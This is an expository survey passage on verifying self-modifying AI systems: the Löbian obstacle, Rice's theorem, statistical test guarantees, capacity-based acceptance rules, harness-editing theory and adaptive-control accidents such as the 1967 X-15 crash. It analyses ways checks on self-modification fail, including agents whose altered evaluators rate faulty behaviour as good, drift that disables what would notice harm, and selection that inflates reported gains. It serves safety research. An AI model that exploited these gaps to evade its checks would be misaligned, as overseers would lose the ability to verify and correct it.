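Suppose an agent takes an action only if its proof system, T, proves that the action is safe, and the action in question is building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The notation □φ means "T proves φ".

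1. Before building the successor, the agent must prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. All it knows about a future action b is that the successor will have proved b safe, or □(b is safe).
3. It therefore needs T to prove □(b is safe) → (b is safe) for every action b that the successor might take.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ.
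5. So T can prove the statement in step 3 only for actions that T can already prove safe.

To approve a successor, the agent would have to prove in advance that every possible action is safe, including actions the successor would never take because they are dangerous. It can't prove that those actions are safe, so it can't approve the successor. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even though the successor is just a faster copy with the same standards.

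Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. If we add the assumption that φ is false, the enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the enlarged system is inconsistent only if T proves φ. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

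The Gödel machine can run into the same obstacle. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of its proof searcher, so that the machine makes provably good changes sooner. To prove that this helps, the machine needs to show that changes it proves good are in fact good, which is the kind of statement in step 3. A rewrite avoids this difficulty if it leaves the searcher's decisions and their timing unchanged and gives the time it saves to the problem solver. Schmidhuber's guarantee still holds for any change the machine makes, but the obstacle may leave the machine with few changes to make.

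### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is for each successor to use a weaker proof system than its predecessor. A system T₁₀₀ can include an axiom that everything T₉₉ proves is true, T₉₉ can include a similar axiom about T₉₈, and so on. No system assumes that its own proofs are true, so this avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem. But each replacement lowers the level by one, so an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can replace its reasoner only 100 times, and its last version can't approve a successor of the same kind.

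Letting an agent trust later versions of itself creates a different problem. Say an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each morning it may wait if it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. If it fully trusts tomorrow's version, it can always prove this, so it waits every day and never presses the button. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls this the procrastination paradox and shows that simple approaches in one formal model lead either to it or to the Löbian obstacle.

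A designer can also keep the proof checker fixed and let everything else change. The agent then never has to approve a new checker, and the fixed checker can still oversee a very capable agent. But the agent can't repair a flaw in the checker or adopt a stronger proof system.

Another option is to give up certainty. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove, but it doesn't stop an agent from being 99.9% confident that its successor's conclusions are true. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it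 would have chosen before it saw its evidence.

"Logical Induction", a 2016 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes probabilistic self-trust more precise. It describes a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The paper proves that the method comes to trust its own later judgements, in the sense that if it supposes it will later give a statement a high probability, it gives the statement a high probability now. But this holds only in the limit as computing time grows, so it doesn't bound the error at any particular time. The result also concerns beliefs, and a self-modifying agent needs a further argument that acting on those beliefs will lead to good changes.

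### Rice's theorem

While the Löbian obstacle concerns a system that judges successors like itself, Rice's theorem (1953) limits any general method for checking programs. It covers every property that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

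The proof uses Turing's discovery that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program is safe, and suppose that a program that does nothing counts as unsafe. For any program A, we can build a new program that runs A first and then behaves like some known safe program. If A halts, the new program is safe. If A never halts, the new program is unsafe because it never does anything. The checker could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. If doing nothing counts as safe, the same argument works with a known unsafe program.

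Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer, is always right and works for all programs. It doesn't rule out:

- a proof that one particular program is safe
- a checker that accepts only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe
- a restricted programming language in which every program is easy to check
- a check on how a program is written, such as whether it contains a certain instruction

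Linux takes the second approach to the BPF programs that run in its core. Before loading one, it checks that the program will finish and will use only permitted memory. It rejects any program that it can't verify, including some harmless ones, which programmers then have to rewrite.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes something similar for programs that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification must come with a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing. Checking a finished proof is usually much faster than finding one, so the checker can be small and simple.

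Proof-based methods work only for properties that someone can state exactly. A proof might show that an agent never calls the "delete file" command without asking a person first, but the agent could still wipe a file by overwriting it with blanks, which the property doesn't cover. Continued operation is easier to specify than good judgement, so a changed system may come with a proof that it won't crash but no proof that its goals are intact.

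Real computers also have finite memory, so Rice's theorem, which concerns programs with unlimited memory, does not strictly apply. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about machines with a limited lifetime. A checker could in principle go through every state a finite machine can reach, but just 300 bits of memory have about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Proofs about finite machines therefore depend on the program's structure too.

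### A 2026 claim that nobody can check the next version

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches the much more pessimistic conclusion that no algorithm can use a system's certified safety today to determine whether the system will still be safe after its next self-modification. The paper appeared as a preprint in June 2026, before any journal's peer review.

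In the paper, "safe" can stand for any property of a program's behaviour, and an update rule Φ turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). The central theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether

x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- A program that never produces any output is unsafe, and so is its next version.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
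- Φ depends only on behaviour, so two programs that behave identically have next versions that behave identically.

Under these assumptions, keeping the same safety status is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies. This argument is sound, but the paper's conclusion about systems already known to be safe does not follow from it.

The paper's own example shows why. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input. The update keeps the program's answer to input 0 and removes all its other answers. The next version is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that the update will make it unsafe. The hard part is finding out whether the current program is safe, a problem Rice's theorem already covers.

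A weaker claim is true, namely that prediction is impossible in general for some update rules and trivial for others. Call a program safe if it answers input 0 with 0, and suppose the update shifts every answer by one, so that the new program answers input 0 as the old one answered input 1. This rule meets all the assumptions. Knowing that the old program is safe doesn't help, because its answer to input 1 could be anything, and no algorithm can determine for every safe program whether that answer is 0.

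Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, which is too strong as a general claim. For example, a program could always answer 0 to input 0 but rewrite its answers to all other inputs each night, and anyone could certify that its answer to input 0 will never change. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that limiting Φ to a small set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this reduces the system's ability to improve.

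The assumptions also fit real agents poorly. A language model editing an agent reads the agent's code, so it might well edit two programs differently even if they behave identically. The second assumption fails for a system that keeps only changes with a valid proof of safety, because no safe version ever becomes unsafe. Such a system, however, has to pass up safe options whose proofs are too complex, as Gumbau Mezquita notes.

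The paper also points out that if a system starts running its new version before the check finishes, it acts without certification until then. Its developers can avoid this by making it wait, but then every change causes a delay.

### Proof or trial and error

Few real systems have exact specifications and true axioms for all their parts, so researchers disagree about whether self-modification needs proof. Some think a careful system can instead try changes and watch what happens.

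They argue that many serious bugs make a system worse without breaking it. OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2, played well even though a bug in its training penalized it for reaching level 25. A system with a fault like this would probably still be competent enough to notice that it had got worse and undo the change. It could also try each change on a copy first, using tests chosen to reveal harm as well as benefit. People already improve complicated machines without formal proofs.

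Supporters of testing also expect a generally capable AI to see which changes are dangerous. It would take more care over changes that might affect its ability to find and fix mistakes. Errors that cancel each other out should also be easy to catch, because removing only one would cause an obvious drop in performance.

Defenders of proof reply that all this depends on the part of the system that notices failures. Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules, sometimes damaged itself so badly that its programmer had to notice that it had stopped working and restart it. A change to how a system judges its results could be worse, because the new version might rate its own faulty behaviour as good and never undo the change. When a capable system first becomes able to change itself, it may lack the theory of self-modification it needs to recognize this danger in advance.

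Tests also leave some inputs unchecked. Gumbau Mezquita describes a program that behaves correctly on every input in a finite test and incorrectly on all others, and that changes whenever the test does, so it always passes. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that such a program is unlikely to arise by accident. The example also assumes that the tester looks only at behaviour. A tester that reads the code might find the fault.

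The other main argument for proof is that small risks add up over a long sequence of changes. If the risks are independent, a system that makes a billion changes and wants a 99% chance of avoiding any fatal one can accept a risk of only about one in 100 billion per change. No realistic amount of testing could show that each change is that safe. Proofs from the same axioms don't fail independently, so if there is a 99% chance that the axioms are true, there is a 99% chance that all billion proofs hold.

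This argument is weaker when the axioms come from measurement. Each change may take a component further from the conditions in which engineers measured it, so an axiom that was true for the first thousand changes can be false for the next. The risk then builds up even though every proof is valid. Supporters of testing add that statistical methods can also limit the total risk over a long run.

Whether a system needs proof or can rely on trial and error depends largely on which part it changes. Trial and error works well for a sorting routine or a prompt, as long as an unchanged evaluator can measure the result and restore the old version. It works badly for the rule for accepting changes, the safeguards and the means of restoring old versions, because a fault in these parts can prevent its own detection or reversal. These parts are also the most realistic candidates for proof because they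 are often small.

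## Arguments from statistics: what tests can guarantee about a changed system

Without a proof, the evidence that a change is safe has to come from tests. Statistics can turn test results into guarantees, but these hold only with some probability and only for tasks like those tested.

### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a changed system passes n tests in a row, and each test is an independent random draw from the tasks it will face. If its true failure rate is p, it had a probability of (1 − p)^n of passing them all. The highest failure rate that leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies

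(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. After 300 clean tests, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails no more than about 1% of the time.

This result applies only to the version that took the tests. If an agent passes 300 tests but edits itself after every 30, each of its ten versions has passed only 30, which supports an upper limit of only about 10% on each version's failure rate. Tests from before an edit still count only for tasks that the edit can't affect.

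The result also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose one request in a thousand asks an agent to delete a file, and after an edit the agent always deletes the wrong one. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, so it has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests.

Showing that a change meets the one-in-100-billion limit on failure that defenders of proof have in mind would take about 300 billion clean tests. Raising a tester's confidence, however, takes relatively few extra tests. A version that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, and about a one in 100 billion chance of passing 2,500. Tests can therefore rule out common failures over a very long series of changes, but they are a poor way to rule out rare catastrophes.

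### Why the best of many changes looks better than it is

A self-modifying system usually tries many changes and keeps the best. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of solving each problem, and its editor writes 100 changes that have no effect. The editor scores every version on the same 100 problems. Luck typically moves a score by about five points, and the highest of 100 such scores is about 12 points too high on average. The editor therefore picks a version that scored about 72 and records a large improvement, but it still solves only 60% of new problems.

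With 1,000 useless changes, the highest score would be about 76. Picking the highest score could also easily miss a real improvement. If one of the 100 changes raised the true success rate to 65%, it would usually score well below the luckiest of the other 99.

One remedy is to score the winning change again on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing it. Most of the best-scoring random weight changes in large networks failed this check. But held-out tasks lose their value if the editor keeps reusing them, because they then become part of the selection.

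Another remedy is to require more tests when there are more candidates. If k candidates each have a failure rate of p, the chance that at least one of them passes all n tests is at most k(1 − p)^n. To keep this bound below 5% for p = 1%, each candidate must pass about 300 tests if there is one candidate, 760 if there are a hundred and 1,670 if there are a million. Because this number grows slowly, a moderate number of tests is enough even for a huge list. The editor can even look at the results before choosing, as long as the list was complete before the tests began.

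### Capacity and learning

An agent that writes its own code has no finite list of candidates, because it can produce endlessly many versions. Learning theory deals with an infinite set of candidates by measuring its capacity, most often with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of examples for which the set can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

For example, some rules label every number above a threshold "yes" and all others "no". Depending on the threshold, a single number can get either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so these rules have a VC dimension of 1. Rules that label a number "yes" wherever a polynomial of degree k is positive have a VC dimension of k + 1. A polynomial of degree 9 can therefore match any labels on ten examples, even labels chosen by coin flips, so a perfect fit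 is no evidence that the rule will work on an eleventh example.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study whether a learner that can change its own capacity keeps a distribution-free guarantee. Such a guarantee means that some fixed number of examples is enough to bring the learner close to the best available rule with high probability, whatever mix of examples it faces. The paper divides self-modification into five axes.

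| Axis | What changes | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The learning rule, such as the size of training steps | Harmless at limited capacity if the learner still finds nearly the best fit to its training data; no help at unlimited capacity |
| Representational | The set of functions the learner can choose from | The guarantee survives only if capacity stays below a fixed limit |
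| Architectural | Wiring, depth, width and the flow of information | Same as for the representational axis, because each architecture comes with its own set of functions |
| Substrate | The machine and memory the learner runs on | None if the new machine can compute the same things; too little memory can destroy the guarantee |
| Metacognitive | The rule that selects and accepts changes | Can preserve the guarantee by rejecting changes that add too much capacity |

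A learner can keep running after it loses the guarantee. To learn a threshold, it has to store the threshold in some form. If it moves itself to a device with only ten memory states, it can end up with at most ten rules, however many examples it sees. It will still answer every question, but it can never learn the right answers for most thresholds.

### The reachable-family theorem

The theorem depends on which sets of functions the agent can reach through its own decisions. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the agent makes a change when it can prove that the change raises its utility immediately. The policy-reachable family contains every set of functions that the agent could reach from its starting state by following this rule. If an agent can write polynomials of any degree but its rule never accepts a degree above 5, its reachable capacity is 6.

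The main theorem is that the agent keeps its distribution-free guarantee if and only if

sup VC(H′) < ∞

where H′ ranges over the sets of functions in the reachable family, and sup is the smallest number that none of their VC dimensions exceeds. In other words, some fixed limit K must cover everything the agent might turn itself into.

The proof has two halves. Suppose first that the limit K exists. A standard result then shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rate measured on n examples differs from the true error rate by no more than

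ε = c√((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

for every available function at once, where c is a constant. This gap shrinks as n grows, so the function that fits the training data best is also close to the best overall.

The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to its VC dimension, k. If k can grow without limit, no fixed number of examples is enough for every state the agent might reach.

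Wang and colleagues also show how an agent could lose the guarantee through changes that all look like improvements. They give it a utility that rises when it fits its training data better and, at least slightly, when its capacity grows. If an edit that adds capacity and fits the data perfectly is always available, the agent keeps accepting such edits. Even without the reward for capacity, an agent whose growth is unrestricted can still end up with no limit on its capacity.

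The theorem's proof assumes that all the sets of functions the agent can reach fit inside one larger family of limited capacity, which the theorem's short statement does not make clear. Limiting the capacity of each set separately is not enough. For example, an agent whose set always contains exactly one function, which it can replace with any other, has a VC dimension of zero at every step, yet over time it can fit any data. Anyone who applies the theorem therefore has to check the capacity of the larger family too.

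In practice, the size of K relative to the number of examples also matters more than whether capacity is finite. Real computers have finite memory, so every real agent has finite capacity and the theorem's guarantee applies to it. But K may be so large that the guarantee requires more data than anyone will ever collect.

### The Two-Gate rule

To keep an agent within its limit, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions, or gates. The agent accepts a change only if:

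- its measured error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the gap from the formula above and τ is a safety margin
- the new version belongs to a family, chosen in advance, whose capacity is at most K

Suppose ε is two percentage points and τ is one. A change then has to lower the measured error by five points, say from 20% to 15%. Each measurement may be off by two points, so the old version's true error is at least 18% and the new version's is at most 17%. The change therefore lowered the true error by at least one point.

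Every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ, so the system can accept only a limited number of changes. If the true error starts at 20%, the best function in the family has an error of 5%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 15 changes.

The agent can reuse the same validation set for all these decisions, even if it chooses each edit after seeing the earlier results. This works because the guarantee covers every function in the family at once, as it did for the list of a million candidates. But the agent has to choose the family, the cap and the margins before it sees the validation data. If it uses the data to adjust any of them, it needs new data or a special method for reusing old data.

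The rule needs a lot of data. If K is 31, the confidence is 95% and the constant c is 1, reducing ε to one percentage point takes about 340,000 validation examples. For a common type of neural network, Wang and colleagues cite a capacity limit proportional to W log W, where W is the number of weights. With a billion weights and the same constants, the agent would need about 200 trillion examples. Wang and colleagues suggest simpler stand-ins for capacity, such as the number of weights or the number of tools in an agent's library, but a stand-in supports the guarantee only if it is never lower than the true capacity.

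### Experiments with polynomials

Wang and colleagues tested the rule in a small simulation. A classifier could raise the degree of its polynomial step by step, up to 30. It had 150 training examples and 60 validation examples, and they measured its error on 1,000 further examples, with five random seeds. The final error was 35.0% under the Two-Gate rule and 40.9% under a "destructive" policy, which accepted any increase in capacity that did not worsen the fit to the training data.

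The simulation flipped 35% of the labels at random, so even a perfect classifier would have got about 35% of them wrong. The Two-Gate classifier therefore did about as well as possible, and the extra capacity reduced accuracy.

It's less clear that the capacity cap caused the better result. The destructive policy ignored the validation data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cap from that of checking changes on new examples. The cap was 31 and the highest degree was 30, so if the simulation measured capacity as degree plus one, as these numbers suggest, the cap never excluded anything.

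The simulation also had to depart from the theory. With 60 validation examples and c = 1, ε is about 75 percentage points, so no change could pass. The simulation set c to 0.10, which lowers ε to about 7.5 points. That is too small for the guarantee to hold, because chance alone typically moves a single classifier's error on 60 examples by about six points.

A further simulation changed the learning rule but kept the same set of functions. It trained a classifier on 500 examples for up to 50,000 steps, with 20 random seeds. The capped version stopped once its step sizes added up to 2.5. The gap between its errors on training data and on new data stayed small, while the uncapped version had a larger gap that persisted. A small gap doesn't guarantee good performance, because a classifier that stops too early can do equally badly on both kinds of data.

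Practitioners can object to capacity limits because modern neural networks often work well with far more capacity than these bounds allow. Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized model may be fine, but an agent that adds capacity over hundreds of edits accumulates risk. Their simulations can't settle this, since they include no large networks and at most 30 increases in capacity. An agent that exceeds the cap loses a guarantee against the worst case, but it may still learn well on the tasks it actually faces.

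### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A deployed agent can break both assumptions. Its users may bring harder problems once it improves, which changes the distribution, and if the agent chooses what to practise on, its examples are no longer independent.

Wang and colleagues also analyse one axis at a time, although real agents may change several. They expect the same limit to apply to the combined system, and warn that capping each axis separately won't enforce it. For example, a polynomial of degree 2 with five inputs has 21 terms, which is also the VC dimension of the yes-or-no rules it can form. Raising the degree to 4 gives 126 terms, and doubling the inputs to ten gives 66, but doing both gives 1,001. Two teams that each approved one of these changes could together produce a system with about 48 times the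 original capacity. How to compute a useful limit for a combination of network, memory and tools is an open problem.

The guarantee covers only what the error rate measures. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) tries to extend the theorem to safeguards by treating human feedback, written principles and runtime guardrails as signals that an agent learns from or that people use to control it. If the agent's capacity grows without limit, it can reach a state where a finite set of corrections no longer generalizes. For example, an agent that receives 500 corrections about deleting files might memorize those cases and behave as before in the next new one. This is a plausible way for safety training to fail, but the theorem shows only that it can't be ruled out. Experiments are needed to find out whether it happens in real agents.

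### A theory for agents with a fixed model

Many current agents leave their language model's weights unchanged and modify only the harness, which is everything around the model: prompts, code, tools and the order in which things run. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory for this case based on regressions, which are tasks that an edit breaks while fixing others. The theory doesn't involve capacity.

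Let Z be the share of tasks the current agent fails. The theory describes each change to the harness with two numbers:

- L is the gain on failed tasks, weighted by how common they are. If the agent fails 40% of its tasks and the change lets it solve a quarter of these, L is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.
- D is the average size of the change in expected score on tasks the agent already got right, counting gains as well as losses.

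A change is qualified if L is at least some target λ and D is at most some limit δ. In the worst case, every change on the previously successful tasks is a loss, so the overall gain is at least

λ − (1 − Z)δ

and a qualified change is certain to help if this is positive. In the example, a D of 0.05 could cost at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, which leaves a gain of at least 0.07. With a D of 0.20, the possible loss is 0.12, and the change might do more harm than good.

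The agent can only estimate L, D and Z from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues' rule therefore subtracts the possible error in each estimate before checking whether the gain is positive. They also call their rule Two-Gate, although it has no capacity cap. Their main theorem on this rule limits the probability that the agent adopts a change whose true gain is below the calculated minimum. After each change it adopts, the agent needs new reference data for the new version.

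The gains add up over a series of changes, as long as the error probabilities at all the steps sum to a small total. A tester can keep the total small even for an endless series by giving later steps ever smaller shares of it. If the share of step j is proportional to 1/j² and the total is 5%, then ruling out a 1% failure rate at the hundredth change takes about 1,260 tests without a failure, compared with 300 for a single change. Cai and colleagues also mention SGM, a method that controls the risk of harmful changes across repeated tests, and PACE, which tests a single change and remains valid whenever the tester stops.

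However, a small average change can hide a large change in one group of tasks. A D of 0.05 would allow the agent to fail completely on a group that makes up 5% of the tasks it used to get right. That group could be all the tasks on which it must ask for permission. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter condition that limits the average change in every group above a chosen size. In the worst case, protecting all groups of 5% or more takes about 20 times as many tasks.

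The test score may also differ from the score the designers would give by their own standards. If the two differ by at most 0.04 on any task, a guaranteed gain of 0.07 in the test score could still be a loss of 0.01 by the designers' standards, because the test score might be 0.04 too low for the old version and 0.04 too high for the new one.

### When improvement stalls

An agent that follows this rule can get stuck while better versions still exist. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of its tasks, δ is 0.05, and the possible estimation errors add up to 0.06. The rule has to allow for a loss of 0.045 on previously successful tasks as well as the errors, so it can't approve any further change once the agent's score reaches 0.895, which this agent has already passed. Cai and colleagues propose an alternative rule that subtracts only the losses measured for the particular change, so it can approve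 a harmless change even when the first rule can't.

Even with better rules, testing takes more runs as an agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains become smaller and harder to tell apart from luck. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the expected number of test runs, whatever method the tester uses. In their test design for the alternative rule, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow with the inverse square of that distance, so halving it multiplies the total number of runs by about 16.

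An experiment illustrated the theory with DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science programming problems. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 288 changes to the program around it. A validation test of 48 problems was used to decide which changes to adopt, and a separate audit of 56 problems, with three runs per problem, estimated how good the changes really were. In the audit, 95 of the 288 changes met the target of L ≥ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.50, but the validation test had approved only two of them.

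For example, one rejected change fixed 7 of the 48 validation problems, or about 15%. The lower limit on L was 3.8%, below the required 5%, because there were so few problems and the error probability was split over several candidates and measurements. In the audit, the agent's success rate rose from 56 in 168 runs to 89 in 168 with this change, so the validation test had rejected a large improvement.

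The experiment doesn't directly test the main theorem. In the group of problems where this change arose, the agent initially failed 39 of the 56 audit problems. At that failure rate, an L of 0.05 and a D of 0.50 would allow a net loss of about 0.10, so meeting the target doesn't guarantee an improvement. A stricter target of L ≥ 0.10 and D ≤ 0.25 guarantees one in that group. In the audit, 26 of the 288 changes met it, and the validation test approved none. The 95 and the 26 are based on estimates, so some of those changes probably met their target by luck.

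Still, the experiment shows that with only a few dozen test problems, a rule that rarely accepts a bad change will also reject most good ones. Accepting whatever scores best avoids this, but it lets through useless changes like the ones that appeared to gain 12 points.

A change can also improve an agent's work while ending its ability to improve further. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first change leaves the agent unable to produce another qualified one, a loss that no test of ordinary tasks would reveal.

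### Agents with imperfect judgement

An agent might judge changes by their expected consequences instead of by a fixed test. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models a perfectly rational agent that can rewrite its policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its utility function. In this model, the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent has no reason to adopt a worse policy or a different goal.

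Real agents are not perfectly rational. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines four imperfections: an agent might have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of its environment, discount the future at the wrong rate, or sometimes choose actions slightly worse than the best. In the paper's model, the harm from the first three does not grow over time, but the fourth can make performance deteriorate exponentially.

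Discounting can lead an agent to accept a change that later makes it useless. Suppose an agent values each step 10% less than the one before and may overlook any loss smaller than 1% of its total expected value. A change that makes it useless from step 44 onwards reduces that total by slightly less than 1%, because 0.9^44 is about 0.0097, so the agent might accept it. The loss it could overlook, measured when the loss occurs, doubles with about every seven steps of delay. An agent that can't modify itself is better protected because it makes a new decision at step 44 and would notice that its entire remaining value was at stake, whereas a self-modifying agent may by then have replaced the part that would notice.

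An agent with wrong values avoids this decline because it still pursues those values competently, which includes protecting them from change. Its behaviour stays about as wrong as it was at the start. The exponential result is a worst case, in which the agent's small errors consistently favour harmful changes. Random errors would often lead to harmless changes, but pressure from someone who profits from the agent's mistakes could bring it closer to the worst case.

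Acceptance tests that tolerate small losses can allow a similar drift in performance. A rule that lets each edit lower the true success rate by up to half a percentage point could lose ten points over 20 edits, even if every measurement is exact. Comparing each new version with the original, as well as with the previous version, would catch this. Requiring a real gain from every edit, as Wang and colleagues' Two-Gate rule does, would also prevent it.

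## The record of self-adjusting controllers, evolved circuits and learned optimisers

Engineers built self-adjusting machines long before they built AI agents. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) reviews seven decades of adaptive control, in which a controller changes its own settings while running a machine that its designers do not fully understand. Some of these systems later ran in conditions outside their tested range.

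### Switching between two stable rules

A test of one version at a time can miss failures that come from moving between versions. Suppose a controller has two errors to remove, x and y, and can use either of two rules at each step:

- Rule A: new x = 0.5x + 2y, new y = 0.5y
- Rule B: new x = 0.5x, new y = 2x + 0.5y

Written as matrices, the two rules are A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. A matrix's eigenvalues give the factors by which errors eventually grow or shrink when the same rule runs repeatedly. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so either rule used alone removes any error. The table starts from x = 0 and y = 1.

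| Step | Rule A every time (x, y) | A and B in turn (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 0.25 | 1, 4.25 |
| 4 | 1, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.1 |
| 6 | 0.38, 0.02 | 20.2, 85.5 |

Each rule halves both errors but also adds twice one error to the other. With A alone, y soon disappears and stops adding to x. When the rules alternate, B keeps adding twice x to y. The product of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so the errors grow by that factor every two steps.

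Switching between unstable rules can also produce a stable system, as *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) points out. If one rule doubles error x and cuts error y to a tenth, and another cuts x to a tenth and doubles y, each is unstable alone. Alternating them shrinks both errors to a fifth of their previous size every two steps.

The usual remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the system must keep one rule before it switches again. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) explains the idea in terms of energy: each switch adds some, and a stable rule needs time to dissipate it. For A and B, the growth over a full cycle depends on how many steps each rule runs:

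| Steps before each switch | Growth in the errors per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

Four steps are just too few. Five are enough even if the switches come at irregular intervals, because five or more steps of either rule shrink the combined size of the errors by at least a third.

A looser rule sets a minimum only for the average time between switches. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits Morse and Hespanha with developing both versions. The looser rule allows bursts of switching, and ten switches in ten steps would multiply the errors from A and B by about 1,800 before a quiet period could reduce them. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a time between switches is safe as a minimum but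 not as an average.

An agent that repeatedly applies and reverts an edit could have the same problem if something, such as its notes, carries over between versions. Nobody has equations for calculating a dwell time for such an agent. But a tester can run the versions alternately, as well as separately, and check whether errors build up in the notes.

### The X-15 accident of November 1967

The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. It flew through both dense air and very thin air, where its control surfaces had little effect. The right gain (how strongly the surfaces respond to an error) therefore changed a great deal during a flight. The pilot could select the gain on two of the three aircraft, while the third had a system called the MH-96 that set its own gain.

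*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how the MH-96 adaptive controller monitored the frequencies at which instability was likely to appear. It lowered the gain when it detected oscillation there and otherwise raised it, so the gain stayed about as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the X-15 with the MH-96 at least as highly as the other two X-15s, especially during re-entry.

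On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took it up for its 65th flight. About a minute after launch, a motor in one of the experiments began to arc, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. According to NASA's biography of the pilot, *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft had drifted 15 degrees off its heading by the time it reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, and on the way down it entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and in a steep dive, but high enough that Adams had a good chance of pulling out.

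The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. According to NASA, this prevented the gain changer from reducing pitch as the air pressure on the aircraft rose. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that the control surfaces swung to the limits of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started, and Adams died.

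Investigators disagree about how Adams got into the spin. The original accident board blamed distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the experiment, which had not been environmentally tested because nobody classed it as flight-critical, and on ground controllers who kept telling Adams he was doing well. Both conclude that the MH-96 caused the break-up.

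Barshi and colleagues note that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum, a weakness that was already known. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he switched to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation. The evidence indicates that he forgot, under an extremely high workload.

Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the flight in a simulation, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, dived and went into a limit cycle much as the real one had, but unlike the real one it never recovered from its spin. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the same flight safely. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation can't show this, because they chose the 80% loss to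 reproduce the accident and designed the new controller to handle that kind of loss.

One accident is weak evidence of how often adaptive control fails. The same aircraft had made 64 earlier flights, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA did not abandon the approach, and the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. But the accident shows that a self-adjusting part can work well for years and then turn a recoverable situation into a fatal one.

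### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

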